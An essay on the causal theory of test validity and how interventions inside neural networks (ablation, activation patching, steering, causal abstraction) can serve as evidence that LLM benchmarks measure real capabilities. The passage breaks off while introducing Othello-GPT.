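# The causal account of test validity and interventions inside neural networks

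## What the causal account of validity claims, and the objections to it

In psychological and educational testing, a test is valid when it measures what its makers want it to measure. A spelling test is valid if its scores mostly reflect how well people spell, rather than their eyesight or patience. Validity is harder to judge for tests of intelligence, anxiety or reasoning, which testers can only infer from answers and scores. Psychologists have argued for about a century over what "valid" should mean in such cases and what evidence would show that a test is valid.

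The same argument now concerns large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Researchers rate these models with benchmarks, sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The benchmark GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school word problems, and researchers take its score as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) recruited 29 experts to review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the articles that introduced them, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. Only 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured the phenomenon, even though the reviewers accepted evidence as weak as an author's suggestion that a design captured users' intentions better.

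Good evidence for a test's validity depends on what validity is. One answer, the causal account, is especially interesting for neural networks because researchers can delete, replace or retrain parts of a network and see how this affects its scores, which they can rarely do with people.

### The two conditions

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the measurement outcomes. An attribute is the property that the tester wants to measure, such as temperature or reasoning ability. A construct is the theoretical term, such as "reasoning", that researchers use for a supposed attribute. Scientists may regularly use such a term even though it refers to nothing.

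A mercury thermometer meets both conditions. Temperature exists, and a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand, which changes the reading. The thermometer would not measure temperature if temperature did not exist, however regular the readings, or if temperature had no effect on the mercury and the readings reflected something else.

The definition was deliberately brief. By 2004 validity had come to cover the meaning of scores, their uses and even the social consequences of testing, and Borsboom (2006) complained in *The Attack of the Psychometricians* that psychologists used "construct validity" as a catch-all category for hard measurement problems. The causal definition excludes most of these problems. For example, a valid test can still be biased, since other causes may also affect its scores. The definition also leaves open whether the relevant variation is between individuals or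 within one individual over time.

The causal account also doesn't specify how strong the causal effect must be. *Rethinking psychological measurement* (Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the causal requirement but adds that the relationship must be "of sufficient strength". It also distinguishes the validity potential of a test in the abstract from the realised validity of particular scores. This distinction applies well to language models, since a set of logic puzzles may be a good test of reasoning while the scores of a model that was trained on the answers may reflect only memory.

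### Existence, reference and cause

Borsboom and colleagues contrast their view with the prevailing one in three respects. One is that they treat validity as a question of ontology (what exists), where validity theorists had treated it as a question of epistemology (what anyone is justified in believing). On their view, a test can be valid before anybody has shown that it is, just as a claim can be true while the evidence for it is poor. Validation is the process of finding out whether a test is valid, and researchers who do it with great care may still reach the wrong verdict.

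The causal account also replaces meaning with reference. It holds that a measurement can succeed only if the word for what is being measured refers to something that exists. Many theorists had held instead that a word such as "intelligence" gets its meaning from its role in a theory, and that a test is valid when its scores behave as the theory predicts. But people could refer to gold, and weigh it, long before anyone had a correct theory of what gold is. A rich theory can also give a term a clear meaning even if the term refers to nothing.

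Their best-known arguments are that a test can correlate with an attribute without measuring it, although correlation is the standard evidence in validity research. Height and weight correlate at about .80 in the general population, which is higher than most correlations that psychologists offer in support of their tests, yet a weighing scale does not measure height. Even when two attributes correlate perfectly, so that one perfectly predicts the other, they remain distinct. Thunder and lightning, for example, go together almost perfectly because one electrical discharge produces both. A listener who hears thunder can infer that there was lightning, but has detected only the thunder.

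A low correlation can also mislead. Suppose someone measures a set of rods with two good instruments. If the rods differ in length, the two sets of readings will correlate strongly. If the rods are all equally long, the readings vary only through random error and the correlation falls to about zero, although both instruments still measure length. The size of a correlation therefore depends on which objects the researcher has collected, but what an instrument measures does not seem to.

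Correlations still have some value as evidence. If an attribute causes the scores on two tests, and the people tested differ in that attribute, the scores will usually correlate. The objection to correlational validity is that a correlation between the scores does not establish that the attribute causes them.

### The response process and the balance-scale task

Borsboom and colleagues locate validity in a causal link between the attribute and the score. They therefore conclude that validation research should study the response process, the chain of events between presenting a test item and the answer given, rather than the relation between the measured attribute and other attributes.

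Their main example is the balance-scale task, which comes from Jean Piaget's research on how children's thinking develops. A child sees a beam with pegs at equal distances on either side of a pivot. The experimenter hangs weights on the pegs, holds the beam still, and asks whether it will tip left, tip right or stay level. The attribute is the child's developmental stage, of which the theory has four, and each stage comes with its own strategy:

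- At the lowest stage the child compares only the number of weights.
- At the next, the child also compares distances, but only when the weights are equal.
- Later the child always considers both, and guesses when they point in opposite directions.
- At the highest stage the child multiplies weight by distance on each side and compares the products.

On some items the strategies lead to the same answer, and those items reveal little. The informative ones set the strategies against each other, as in these four arrangements:

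| Left side | Right side | Weight only | Distance if weights are equal | Guess on conflict | Multiply (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weights, peg 2 | 2 weights, peg 2 | left | left | left | left |
| 2 weights, peg 2 | 2 weights, peg 4 | level | right | right | right |
| 3 weights, peg 2 | 2 weights, peg 4 | left | left | guess | right |
| 4 weights, peg 2 | 2 weights, peg 3 | left | left | guess | left |

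In the third arrangement the products are 6 and 8, so the beam tips right, and a child who looks only at the weights gets it wrong. In the fourth the products are 8 and 6, so the beam tips left. The youngest children get this one right for a bad reason, while a more advanced child who guesses among three answers is right a third of the time. On a test split equally between these last two kinds of item, children at the two lower stages would average 50%, those at the third stage 33%, and those at the highest stage 100%.

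The total score therefore falls and then rises as the child develops. A researcher who correlated totals with age or schooling could find a weak relation and discard the test. But if the theory is right, the child's stage determines the strategy and the strategy determines the answer to every item, so the pattern of answers across items measures the stage very well. Borsboom and colleagues therefore treat validity as mostly a question of whether such a theory of response behaviour is true. A researcher can check the theory by looking for patterns of answers that none of its strategies would produce.

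Researchers still have to infer children's strategies from their answers. Few psychological tests have a theory of the response process even as good as this one, so a critic could fairly say that the example favours the causal account.

### Two rival accounts

The nomological account is the oldest of the three main theories. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, wrote for testers who had no single criterion to check a test against. They defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect. They placed each construct in a nomological network, the set of lawlike relations that link it to other constructs and to observations. On this account, researchers validate a test by checking whether its scores show the relations the network predicts.

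Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the procedure with an imaginary test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation alone could equally mean that the test measures proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. But the test also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .68 with an established anxiety scale, and negligibly with social class and vocational aims, so anxiety explains the whole pattern better than ambition does. This procedure is more careful than the slogan "validity is correlation" suggests, and some of the observations come from experiments in which researchers provoke a reaction. However, it doesn't guarantee that a single attribute lies behind the pattern, and Cronbach and Meehl accept that when an expected correlation fails to appear, the fault may lie in either of the two tests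 or in the construct.

The inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane applies validity to the conclusions drawn from test scores rather than to the test itself. Messick treated validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support those conclusions and the actions based on them. Kane turned this into a working method, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts to machine learning. The researcher states the intended inference, specifies the conditions under which it would hold, gathers evidence for and against those conditions, and limits the inference to what the evidence supports. For example, a researcher might want to infer from a model's high mark on a medical licensing exam that it is fit to advise patients. This requires, among other things, that exam questions resemble patients' questions and that the model had not met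 the exam questions in training. The first condition is doubtful, so a careful researcher would claim less.

This method suits people who must decide whether to use a test, and it covers uses and consequences that the causal definition does not. It is less useful for determining what the test measures, because scores may predict later performance very well even when nobody knows what produces them.

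### Circularity and the reality of attributes

An obvious worry about the causal account is that it is circular. Researchers know an attribute such as intelligence only through tests. To find out whether intelligence causes the scores, they would need to observe it in some other way, but any other way of observing it is also a test.

In *Clarifying the concept of validity*, Borgstede, Buntins and Eggert argue that if the measurement procedure defines the attribute, so that "intelligence" just means the result of the intelligence test, then every test is valid by definition. They reach the same result for the representational theory of measurement, which treats measurement as a mapping from relations among objects to relations among numbers. On that theory, a successful mapping has measured the attribute that it defines. They conclude that people who ask about validity are really asking whether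 a scientific term matches the everyday word. They also explicitly reject the requirement that the attribute exist.

A realist can accept the logic but reject the premise, because temperature was never merely whatever thermometers showed. Cronbach and Meehl themselves describe how science escaped this circle. People began with a crude criterion, the feeling of warmth, and noticed that a column of mercury roughly agreed with it. The mercury then turned out to be more consistent than the feeling. For example, it gave nearly constant melting points for samples of the same material. Eventually the kinetic theory explained why heat expands mercury, and people stopped treating the feeling of warmth as the standard. Each step corrected the one before, so the dependence between concept and instrument did no lasting harm. But the history also shows that the process eventually needs an independent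 theory of the mechanism, and nobody has one for most psychological attributes.

Stone (2022), in *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology*, argues that much of the confusion comes from failing to separate construct validity, a feature of a measure relative to a construct, from construct legitimacy, a feature of the construct itself. With the two separated, researchers can discuss how well a questionnaire captures "implicit attitude" as a theory describes it, and separately whether the theory should contain such a thing. The causal account combines both in one definition, since a test of a non-existent attribute fails the first condition. Separating them makes reports clearer when a construct's legitimacy is unsettled, as it is with "reasoning" in a language model. But anyone who uses the score to explain what a person or a model does still has to address whether the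 attribute exists.

How much realism the causal account needs is disputed. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, argues that tests can be valid in Borsboom's sense only if some version of scientific realism is true (roughly, that successful sciences can refer to unobservable things that really exist). He does not treat this as a defect. He thinks the causal account meets realism's requirements about existence and reference, while Messick supplies the methods for justifying claims about attributes, so the supposed rivals may complement each other. That seems right as far as evidence goes, since a researcher can define validity causally and still build the case for it in Kane's orderly way.

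### Attributes that do not cause their indicators

Some constructs fit the causal scheme badly because their indicators cause them, not the reverse. Socioeconomic status is the usual example. Researchers compute it from income, education and occupation, so a raise increases a person's status rather than resulting from it. Methodologists call such constructs formative and contrast them with reflective constructs, which cause their indicators. Peterson, in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, reports that Borsboom and his co-authors took the choice of a reflective model to imply a commitment to the construct's existence, whereas Hood later denied that it must.

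To be consistent, a defender of the causal account should reply that an index of socioeconomic status summarises several attributes and measures nothing beyond them. The income question can be valid for income, but the causal notion of validity does not apply to the index, however useful or well weighted it is. This restriction matters little for status. It could matter more for benchmarks, because 61.2% of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed defined their phenomenon as a composite of several abilities. A composite score may still respond to real causes, one for each component ability, but the test maker must then demonstrate this separately for each ability.

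Borsboom's own later research raised a harder difficulty. After 2004, he and other psychologists in Amsterdam developed network models of mental disorders. The conventional view treats depression as a hidden condition that causes insomnia, fatigue and poor concentration, as a virus causes fever and cough. In a network model, the symptoms cause one another. Insomnia causes fatigue, fatigue impairs concentration, and worry about the resulting failures keeps the person awake. In a similar model of intelligence, growth in one skill promotes growth in others during development. People who do well on one test then tend to do well on others, even though no general ability causes their scores.

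If a network model of depression is correct, an item about tiredness responds to tiredness, and no single underlying attribute causes the variation in answers to all the items. The two conditions for validity would then fail for depression as a common cause, although they may hold for each symptom. This would not refute the definition, which does not assume that every construct corresponds to an attribute, but the definition would apply to fewer constructs, perhaps far fewer.

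A common cause and a network of mutual causes can produce the same correlations, but an intervention can distinguish them. On a simple common-cause model, treating one symptom should leave the others unchanged, so if a doctor cures the insomnia directly and the fatigue lifts too, that supports the network model. McCullough (2017), in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, remarks that scientific realists will value causal evidence for validity above every other kind.

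### Freiesleben's case against the causal account for language models

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives the fullest argument that the causal account is the wrong one for language models. He grants that realism about attributes may be defensible for humans, whose reasoning is at least plausibly connected to biological and cognitive mechanisms. But he finds it unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to show patterns of behaviour that resemble human reasoning. Inferring an attribute from such patterns takes particularly strong evidence, which he thinks the realist must supply.

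One realist response he considers appeals to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its output. If researchers can show that some component causes a regularity in behaviour, the component could be the attribute. Freiesleben allows that such findings give partial support, but he considers them fragmentary. The mechanisms he lists are narrow, concerning a location such as Paris, an object such as the Golden Gate Bridge, or an operation such as addition. He would need to see robust mappings between internal structures and the behaviour associated with a complex capability like reasoning.

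A stricter realist might accept that no valid measurement of model capabilities is possible and speak of capabilities only in humans. Freiesleben thinks this is too restrictive, because talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do, whether or not an attribute underlies it. A more relaxed realist might identify a capability with the corresponding behaviour. Freiesleben objects that the causal part of the account then fails, because different behaviours generally do not cause one another. For example, a model's answers on tests of theory of mind, the ability to track what others believe, may correlate with its answers on reasoning tests without causing them. The account would then describe only statistical relations, which is much the same as a nomological network.

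Freiesleben rejects the inferential account for a different reason: it offers little help in working out what a complex construct is. Kane himself held that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network. Freiesleben therefore recommends that researchers draw up the network before they write any benchmark. For reasoning, he starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which groups narrow tasks under broad capabilities, and broad capabilities under a general factor. Researchers would build a benchmark for each reasoning task, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism, and define the reasoning score as a weighted average of the results. They would then check across many models whether reasoning correlates with working memory, as the theory predicts, and not with abilities the theory treats as distinct, such as emotional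 intelligence. If the data contradicted the theory, he would generally suspect the benchmark first, though the human theory may need revising for machines.

A realist can answer several of these points. The difficulty of finding an attribute affects whether anyone can yet show that a test is valid, but Borsboom and colleagues separate that question of evidence from validity itself. The complaint about narrow mechanisms describes the state of a young field, and even a narrow mechanism can be enough for a valid test. If a network has a mechanism for addition, and changes in that mechanism change its score on sums, then a test of addition can meet both conditions. The causal account would then apply to narrow attributes first. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) attempts broader ones by tying named abilities to sets of weights and recording how benchmark scores change when those weights are disabled,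 though it is a separate question whether the weights correspond to the abilities they are named for.

The argument about behaviour is partly right. Once training has ended, a model's answer to one question cannot influence its answer to another asked separately, the way a sleepless night influences the next day's concentration. The symptom networks described above therefore have no direct counterpart in such answers. But few realists would call the behaviour the cause. They would look for a process inside the model that contributes to both answers, and whether one exists is an open empirical question in each case.

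Freiesleben's own proposal also has the older problem with correlations. If larger models do better at nearly everything, then reasoning and working memory scores will correlate across a leaderboard whatever produces either score. Freiesleben acknowledges that coherence with the network does not establish causation, but he writes that if causal structures exist, systematic correlations will be among their observable consequences. On this reading, his procedure serves to rule out bad benchmarks, and a realist has no reason to reject it.

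### What it is for a model to have a capability

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "capability", which may not name an inner component. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, draw on philosophical work on human abilities to propose a conditional analysis. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it tried, where "tried" is a technical term that doesn't imply agency. On this analysis, a capability is a fact about what would happen over a range of circumstances, so a model can have a capability without being tested for it, or lack one despite a lucky success.

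They identify the model with its core function, which turns a string of text units into scores for the next unit. They treat the prompt, the rule for sampling an answer and the software around the model as background conditions. If a better prompt raises a test score from 40% to 70%, the weights have not changed, so under this definition the model's capability has not changed either. On the causal account, it would therefore be a mistake to treat every such gain as variation in the attribute.

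On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, the realist has less to show than Freiesleben requires, because a capability can exist without a separate module that contains it. But explaining a correct answer by a disposition to answer correctly is close to explaining sleep by a drug's power to induce sleep. The second condition of the causal account is informative only if the disposition has a basis in the model's workings whose variation changes the answers. Harding and Sharadin allow for such a basis. They note that most tests of models set conditions for success on the output alone, but that a researcher could also require the model to represent particular properties of the input, or to carry out certain computations, while producing its answer. A model that recalls the correct sum from its training data would then fail a test of addition that a model which computes the sum would pass.

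## How interventions inside a network work, and when one counts as evidence of validity

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone whether it recalled a sum or computed it. Lin (2027) notes in *From Prompts to Constructs* that good psychometric statistics also leave open what, if anything, a score refers to inside the model. To find out, researchers can change something inside the network and see what happens to the score.

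Psychologists have evidence of this kind about people too. Strokes and surgery damage parts of the brain, magnetic pulses briefly disrupt a patch of cortex, drugs alter memory and attention, and teaching changes what people know. But the damage from a stroke rarely matches the divisions in a theory, a drug acts in many places at once, and most of the informative experiments would be unethical. The effects of a pulse or a drug usually wear off, but researchers can't undo a lesion or a year of schooling, or ask someone the same question twice as if for the first time. With a network, a researcher can change one of its billions of numbers, ask the same question again, and then restore the original exactly.

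### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small, an old model that researchers still use in experiments, has 12 layers.

Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, for example from a name early in a sentence to the last word. The MLP then works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed while the model answers. The numbers the model computes from a particular prompt are its activations.

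Every component adds its output to the vector at its position. The running total is the residual stream, and later components take their input from it. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit makes a token more probable as the next one. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the odds between the two tokens, so a difference of 3.5 means one token is about 33 times as probable as the other.

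### Ablation

Ablation removes the contribution of a component of a network. The researcher records the model's score, overwrites the component's output while the model runs, and records the score again. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on another prompt.

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that it has no special meaning for an activation. If a component's output is always close to 10, zero is a strange input for the later layers rather than an absence of information. Using the mean removes what distinguishes one prompt from another and keeps the rest. Resampling gives the later layers a value that occurs on another prompt, but it also brings in information from that prompt.

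Researchers can also set weights to zero, which removes their contribution on every prompt. Any of these methods can understate a component's importance, because other components may partly compensate for the intervention within the same run, an effect called self-repair.

### Activation patching in both directions

Ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it does. If a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", deleting a component could spoil the answer because that component handles English, or landmarks, or locations. Activation patching narrows down the possibilities by comparing two prompts that differ in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda pair the Colosseum prompt with "The Louvre is in", which changes only the landmark. Pairing it with an Italian version instead would help find where the model represents the language.

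One direction of patching, denoising, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in", but overwrite one activation with the saved value.
3. Measure how far the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome".

In noising, the reverse of denoising, the researcher copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and measures how much of the clean behaviour disappears. This tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, whereas denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

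Restoring a component and corrupting it can give different results. Suppose a component produces the right answer only if two earlier components, A and B, both supply correct information. Restoring A alone then does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one makes the answer wrong. If correct information from either A or B is enough, restoring either one brings back the right answer, and corrupting only one does nothing. A researcher who only restores components, or only corrupts them, can therefore miss real causes.

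The usual measure of a denoising patch is the share of the behaviour that it restores:

share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". If, for example, the difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run, the share is (1.5 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.7, so the patch restores 70% of the behaviour. If noising the same component lowers the difference in the clean run only from 3 to 2, it removes 20% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, perhaps because another component supplies the same information. The share can be negative or greater than 1.

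Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities because components add their outputs together, and so make roughly additive contributions to the logit difference. Raising a token's logit by 2 can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probability can also miss components that suppress the correct answer, according to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024). When *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL during factual recall, the last token of the subject looked more important by probability than by logit difference. Logit differences can mislead too, because a patch that merely damages the corrupted run may lower the wrong answer's logit, which looks like restoring the correct answer. Checking the two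 logits separately shows which one changed.

### Steering

Steering makes whatever a direction in the activations represents stronger or weaker. In a common version, the researcher runs the model on two groups of prompts that differ in some property, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews, and averages the activations at one layer for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction. The researcher then adds a multiple of it while the model processes a new prompt:

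new activation = old activation + α × (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2)

A positive α pushes the activation towards the first group and a negative α pushes it towards the second. Being able to vary α suits the causal account well, since that account is about variation. If the direction represents the attribute, scores on a valid test should rise and fall with α, at least over some range.

A large α, however, produces activations that no ordinary prompt would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that various common interventions push activations outside their natural range. This is sometimes harmless, but it can activate pathways that the model does not otherwise use.

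### Woodward's conditions and the checks that follow

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward set out the conditions an intervention must meet to show that X causes Y. It must change X and override the usual causes of X. It must affect Y only through X, if it affects Y at all. It must also be independent of the other causes of Y. In a drug trial, random assignment keeps the treatment independent of how ill the patients were, and a placebo helps ensure that the treatment does not work through their expectations.

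For a test, X is the attribute and Y is the score. Some of the conditions for an intervention are easy to meet in a network. A patch overrides the activations the prompt would have produced, and the researcher can hold the prompts, the other weights and the scoring rule fixed. It is harder to intervene on an attribute such as reasoning, because researchers can only change weights and activations directly. They have to show that the intervention changed reasoning and that it affected the score only through that change.

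Suppose that deleting some weights lowers a model's score on logic puzzles. The weights may have contributed to reasoning. But they may only have helped the model process lettered answer options, or the deletion may have damaged the network so badly that it does everything worse. These explanations make different predictions, which suggest three checks:

- If the deletion impaired reasoning, scores should also fall on other tests of reasoning with different wording and answer formats. Format is a serious rival explanation, since Lin cites evidence that trivial changes to prompts can shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.
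- If the damage is general, scores should also fall on unrelated tests, such as spelling. A selective effect, which appears on tests that should depend on the attribute and not on tests that shouldn't, counts against general damage.
- If any damage of that size would do, deleting equally many random weights should lower the puzzle score about as much. A fair comparison needs many random draws, from the same layers and the same kinds of weights, because networks tolerate damage better in some places than in others.

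Suppose the deletion lowers scores on two reasoning tests by 30 and 25 points and on a spelling test by 2, while a hundred random deletions lower each score by 1 to 4 points. Neither format nor general damage explains this pattern well. The weights might still have a narrower function than reasoning, such as storing intermediate results that both reasoning tests need. The spelling test might also be so easy that even a badly damaged model passes it. Researchers can address this second possibility by finding another intervention that lowers the spelling score much more than the reasoning scores, which gives a double dissociation.

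A null result is harder to interpret. If deleting a component leaves the score unchanged, the component may be irrelevant to the attribute, or another component may be compensating for its loss.

### When the component is part of the attribute

Under Woodward's conditions, the intervention is separate from the attribute and causes it to change. But if a set of weights realises a model's ability to add, then deleting those weights is itself the loss of that ability, or part of it, rather than a cause of the loss. Similarly, a gas's temperature is the motion of its molecules, so slowing them is lowering the temperature rather than causing it to fall. Philosophers call this relation constitution, and distinguish it from causation.

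In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed mutual manipulability as a test for constitution. A part belongs to the mechanism for an activity if intervening on the part changes the activity and intervening on the activity changes the part. For addition, a researcher would check that deleting a component makes the model add incorrectly, and that the component behaves differently when the model receives sums rather than poems. The second check helps to exclude background conditions such as the power supply. Cutting the power stops the model from adding, but the mains voltage is the same whether the model is adding or writing poems.

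Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected to this in *Constitutive Relevance, Mutual Manipulability, and Fat-Handedness* (2016). An activity consists of what its parts do, so nobody can change the activity without changing some of the parts. Giving the model a sum changes both together, rather than changing the parts by way of the activity. Woodward's original conditions forbid such "fat-handed" interventions, which affect more than their target. Baumgartner and Gebharter relax the conditions to allow for wholes that depend on their parts, but mutual manipulability is then no longer enough to establish constitution. They propose also checking whether every way of changing the activity changes some of its parts, which constitution would explain.

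This is less of a problem for the causal account than it may seem. The account requires the attribute to cause the score, but doesn't specify how an experimenter must change the attribute. If a component realises the attribute, ablating it changes the attribute directly, and the later layers then carry the effect to the answer by ordinary causation. Ablation alone can't establish that the component realises the attribute rather than supporting it from outside, so researchers also need to know what the component computes.

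### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

A single neuron often plays several roles, so researchers commonly patch one direction within a component's activation and leave the rest unchanged. They may find the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction so that patching along it produces a chosen output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed through a pathway the network does not normally use.

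Their toy network copies a number x to its output through three hidden units, which take the values (x, 0, x). The output is the sum of these values, weighted by 0, 2 and 1 respectively. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is dormant, because its value is always zero. Only unit 3 carries x to the output.

When the network receives the input 1, its units hold (1, 0, 1). We then patch in activity from a run with the input 5, along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. The units now hold (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch used the variation in unit 1, which is disconnected from the output, to switch on unit 2, so the result only looks as though units 1 and 2 had carried the input all along.

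Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, in an MLP layer where DAS picked out a direction that seemed to represent the order of two names in a sentence. Patching along it reduced the logit difference between the correct and the incorrect name by 46.7%. Patching the whole MLP activation, which includes that direction, slightly increased the difference, by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. They recommend this removal as a check. A direction in the residual stream passed it, with a reduction of 127.5% after the removal compared with 140.7% before. (Above 100%, the incorrect name has the higher logit on average.)

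Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, showed that the check can also reject a genuine pathway. When they applied it to unit 3 of the toy network, only 20% of the effect survived, so patching from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5. They also considered the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch changed which name the model favoured in at most 4.2% of cases, though the model gets 91.6% of such sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a patch can matter without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues add that a well-supported case would be a discovery about the network's latent structure rather than an illusion.

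A dormant pathway is poor evidence about validity. A model's score depends on the pathways that the test items activate, so a pathway that stays inactive throughout the test cannot explain the answers. Researchers therefore need to know how much of a patch's effect comes through pathways that the test items activate without the patch.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest comparing the effect of patching the learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. The whole-activation patch involves no training and transfers only what the network computed there. In one small model reading film reviews, patching a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer about three times as far as patching the whole activation. Most of this kind of excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the network's own effect instead of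 training it to produce ever larger effects. But an excess does not prove that a direction is spurious, because the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also has a larger effect than the patch of the full residual stream (140.7% versus 123.6%).

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to learn how often patches succeed through the wrong mechanism. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary prompt in the study, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them. When these pathways drove individual neurons outside their usual range, between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes on a task about choosing "he" or "she" relied mainly on the planted pathways.

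In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of successful interventions on subject–verb agreement did so when DAS had to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The detector is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range, so the low figures do not rule out hidden pathways of that kind. Still, they suggest that the problem is much less common in ordinary networks than in networks built to have it.

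### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

Some researchers make a larger claim, that a network carries out a particular algorithm, and causal abstraction is a way to test it. Suppose the task is to decide whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that both pairs contain equal items or neither does. One algorithm checks whether the items in the left pair are equal, does the same for the right pair, and then compares the two results.

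The researcher needs an alignment map, which specifies which part of the network's activations corresponds to each step of the algorithm. The researcher then replaces the part that corresponds to "the left pair is equal" with its value from another input. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the network's output matches the output the algorithm gives after the same swap. This is a harder test than agreement on ordinary answers, because many different algorithms give the same ones.

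The result depends on what kinds of map the researcher allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for every output, each layer has some activation that would produce it. A flexible enough map can in effect compute the algorithm's steps itself and choose activations that give the required output.

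The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but the experiments also included language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. With flexible maps, these models reached 100% interchange accuracy on a name-completion task. A validity test based on this result would find the attribute in a network that could not have it.

The obvious remedy is to restrict the map, and most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations of the activations. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but it does not guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs, although Sutter and colleagues did measure accuracy on held-out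 examples.

That restriction assumes that networks represent the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained language model that realised a causal variable non-linearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly. Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a rotation that combines a neuron that has no causal role with a direction that has one, producing a direction at 45° to each, much as in the toy network above.

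High interchange accuracy is therefore good evidence only if the map is simple, the researcher chose its form in advance, the map works on new inputs, and the same kind of map does much worse on an untrained network. These conditions also apply to the robust mappings between internal structures and reasoning that Freiesleben asks realists to provide. A mapping flexible enough to also fit a network with random weights gives no reason to think that reasoning exists in the trained one.

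## Board positions in a network trained on Othello moves

A board position is much easier to specify than reasoning. Nobody can yet say what reasoning would look like inside a network without relying on the tests meant to measure it. In Othello, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, the rules and the moves so far determine exactly one arrangement of discs, so researchers know what a network ought to represent before they look inside it.

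Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. If three squares in a row are empty, white and black, in that order, Black may play on the empty one. If the white disc were black, that row would no longer make the move legal.

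### A network that sees only moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They never gave the network the rules or a board, and nothing in its input indicates that B4 is next to C4.

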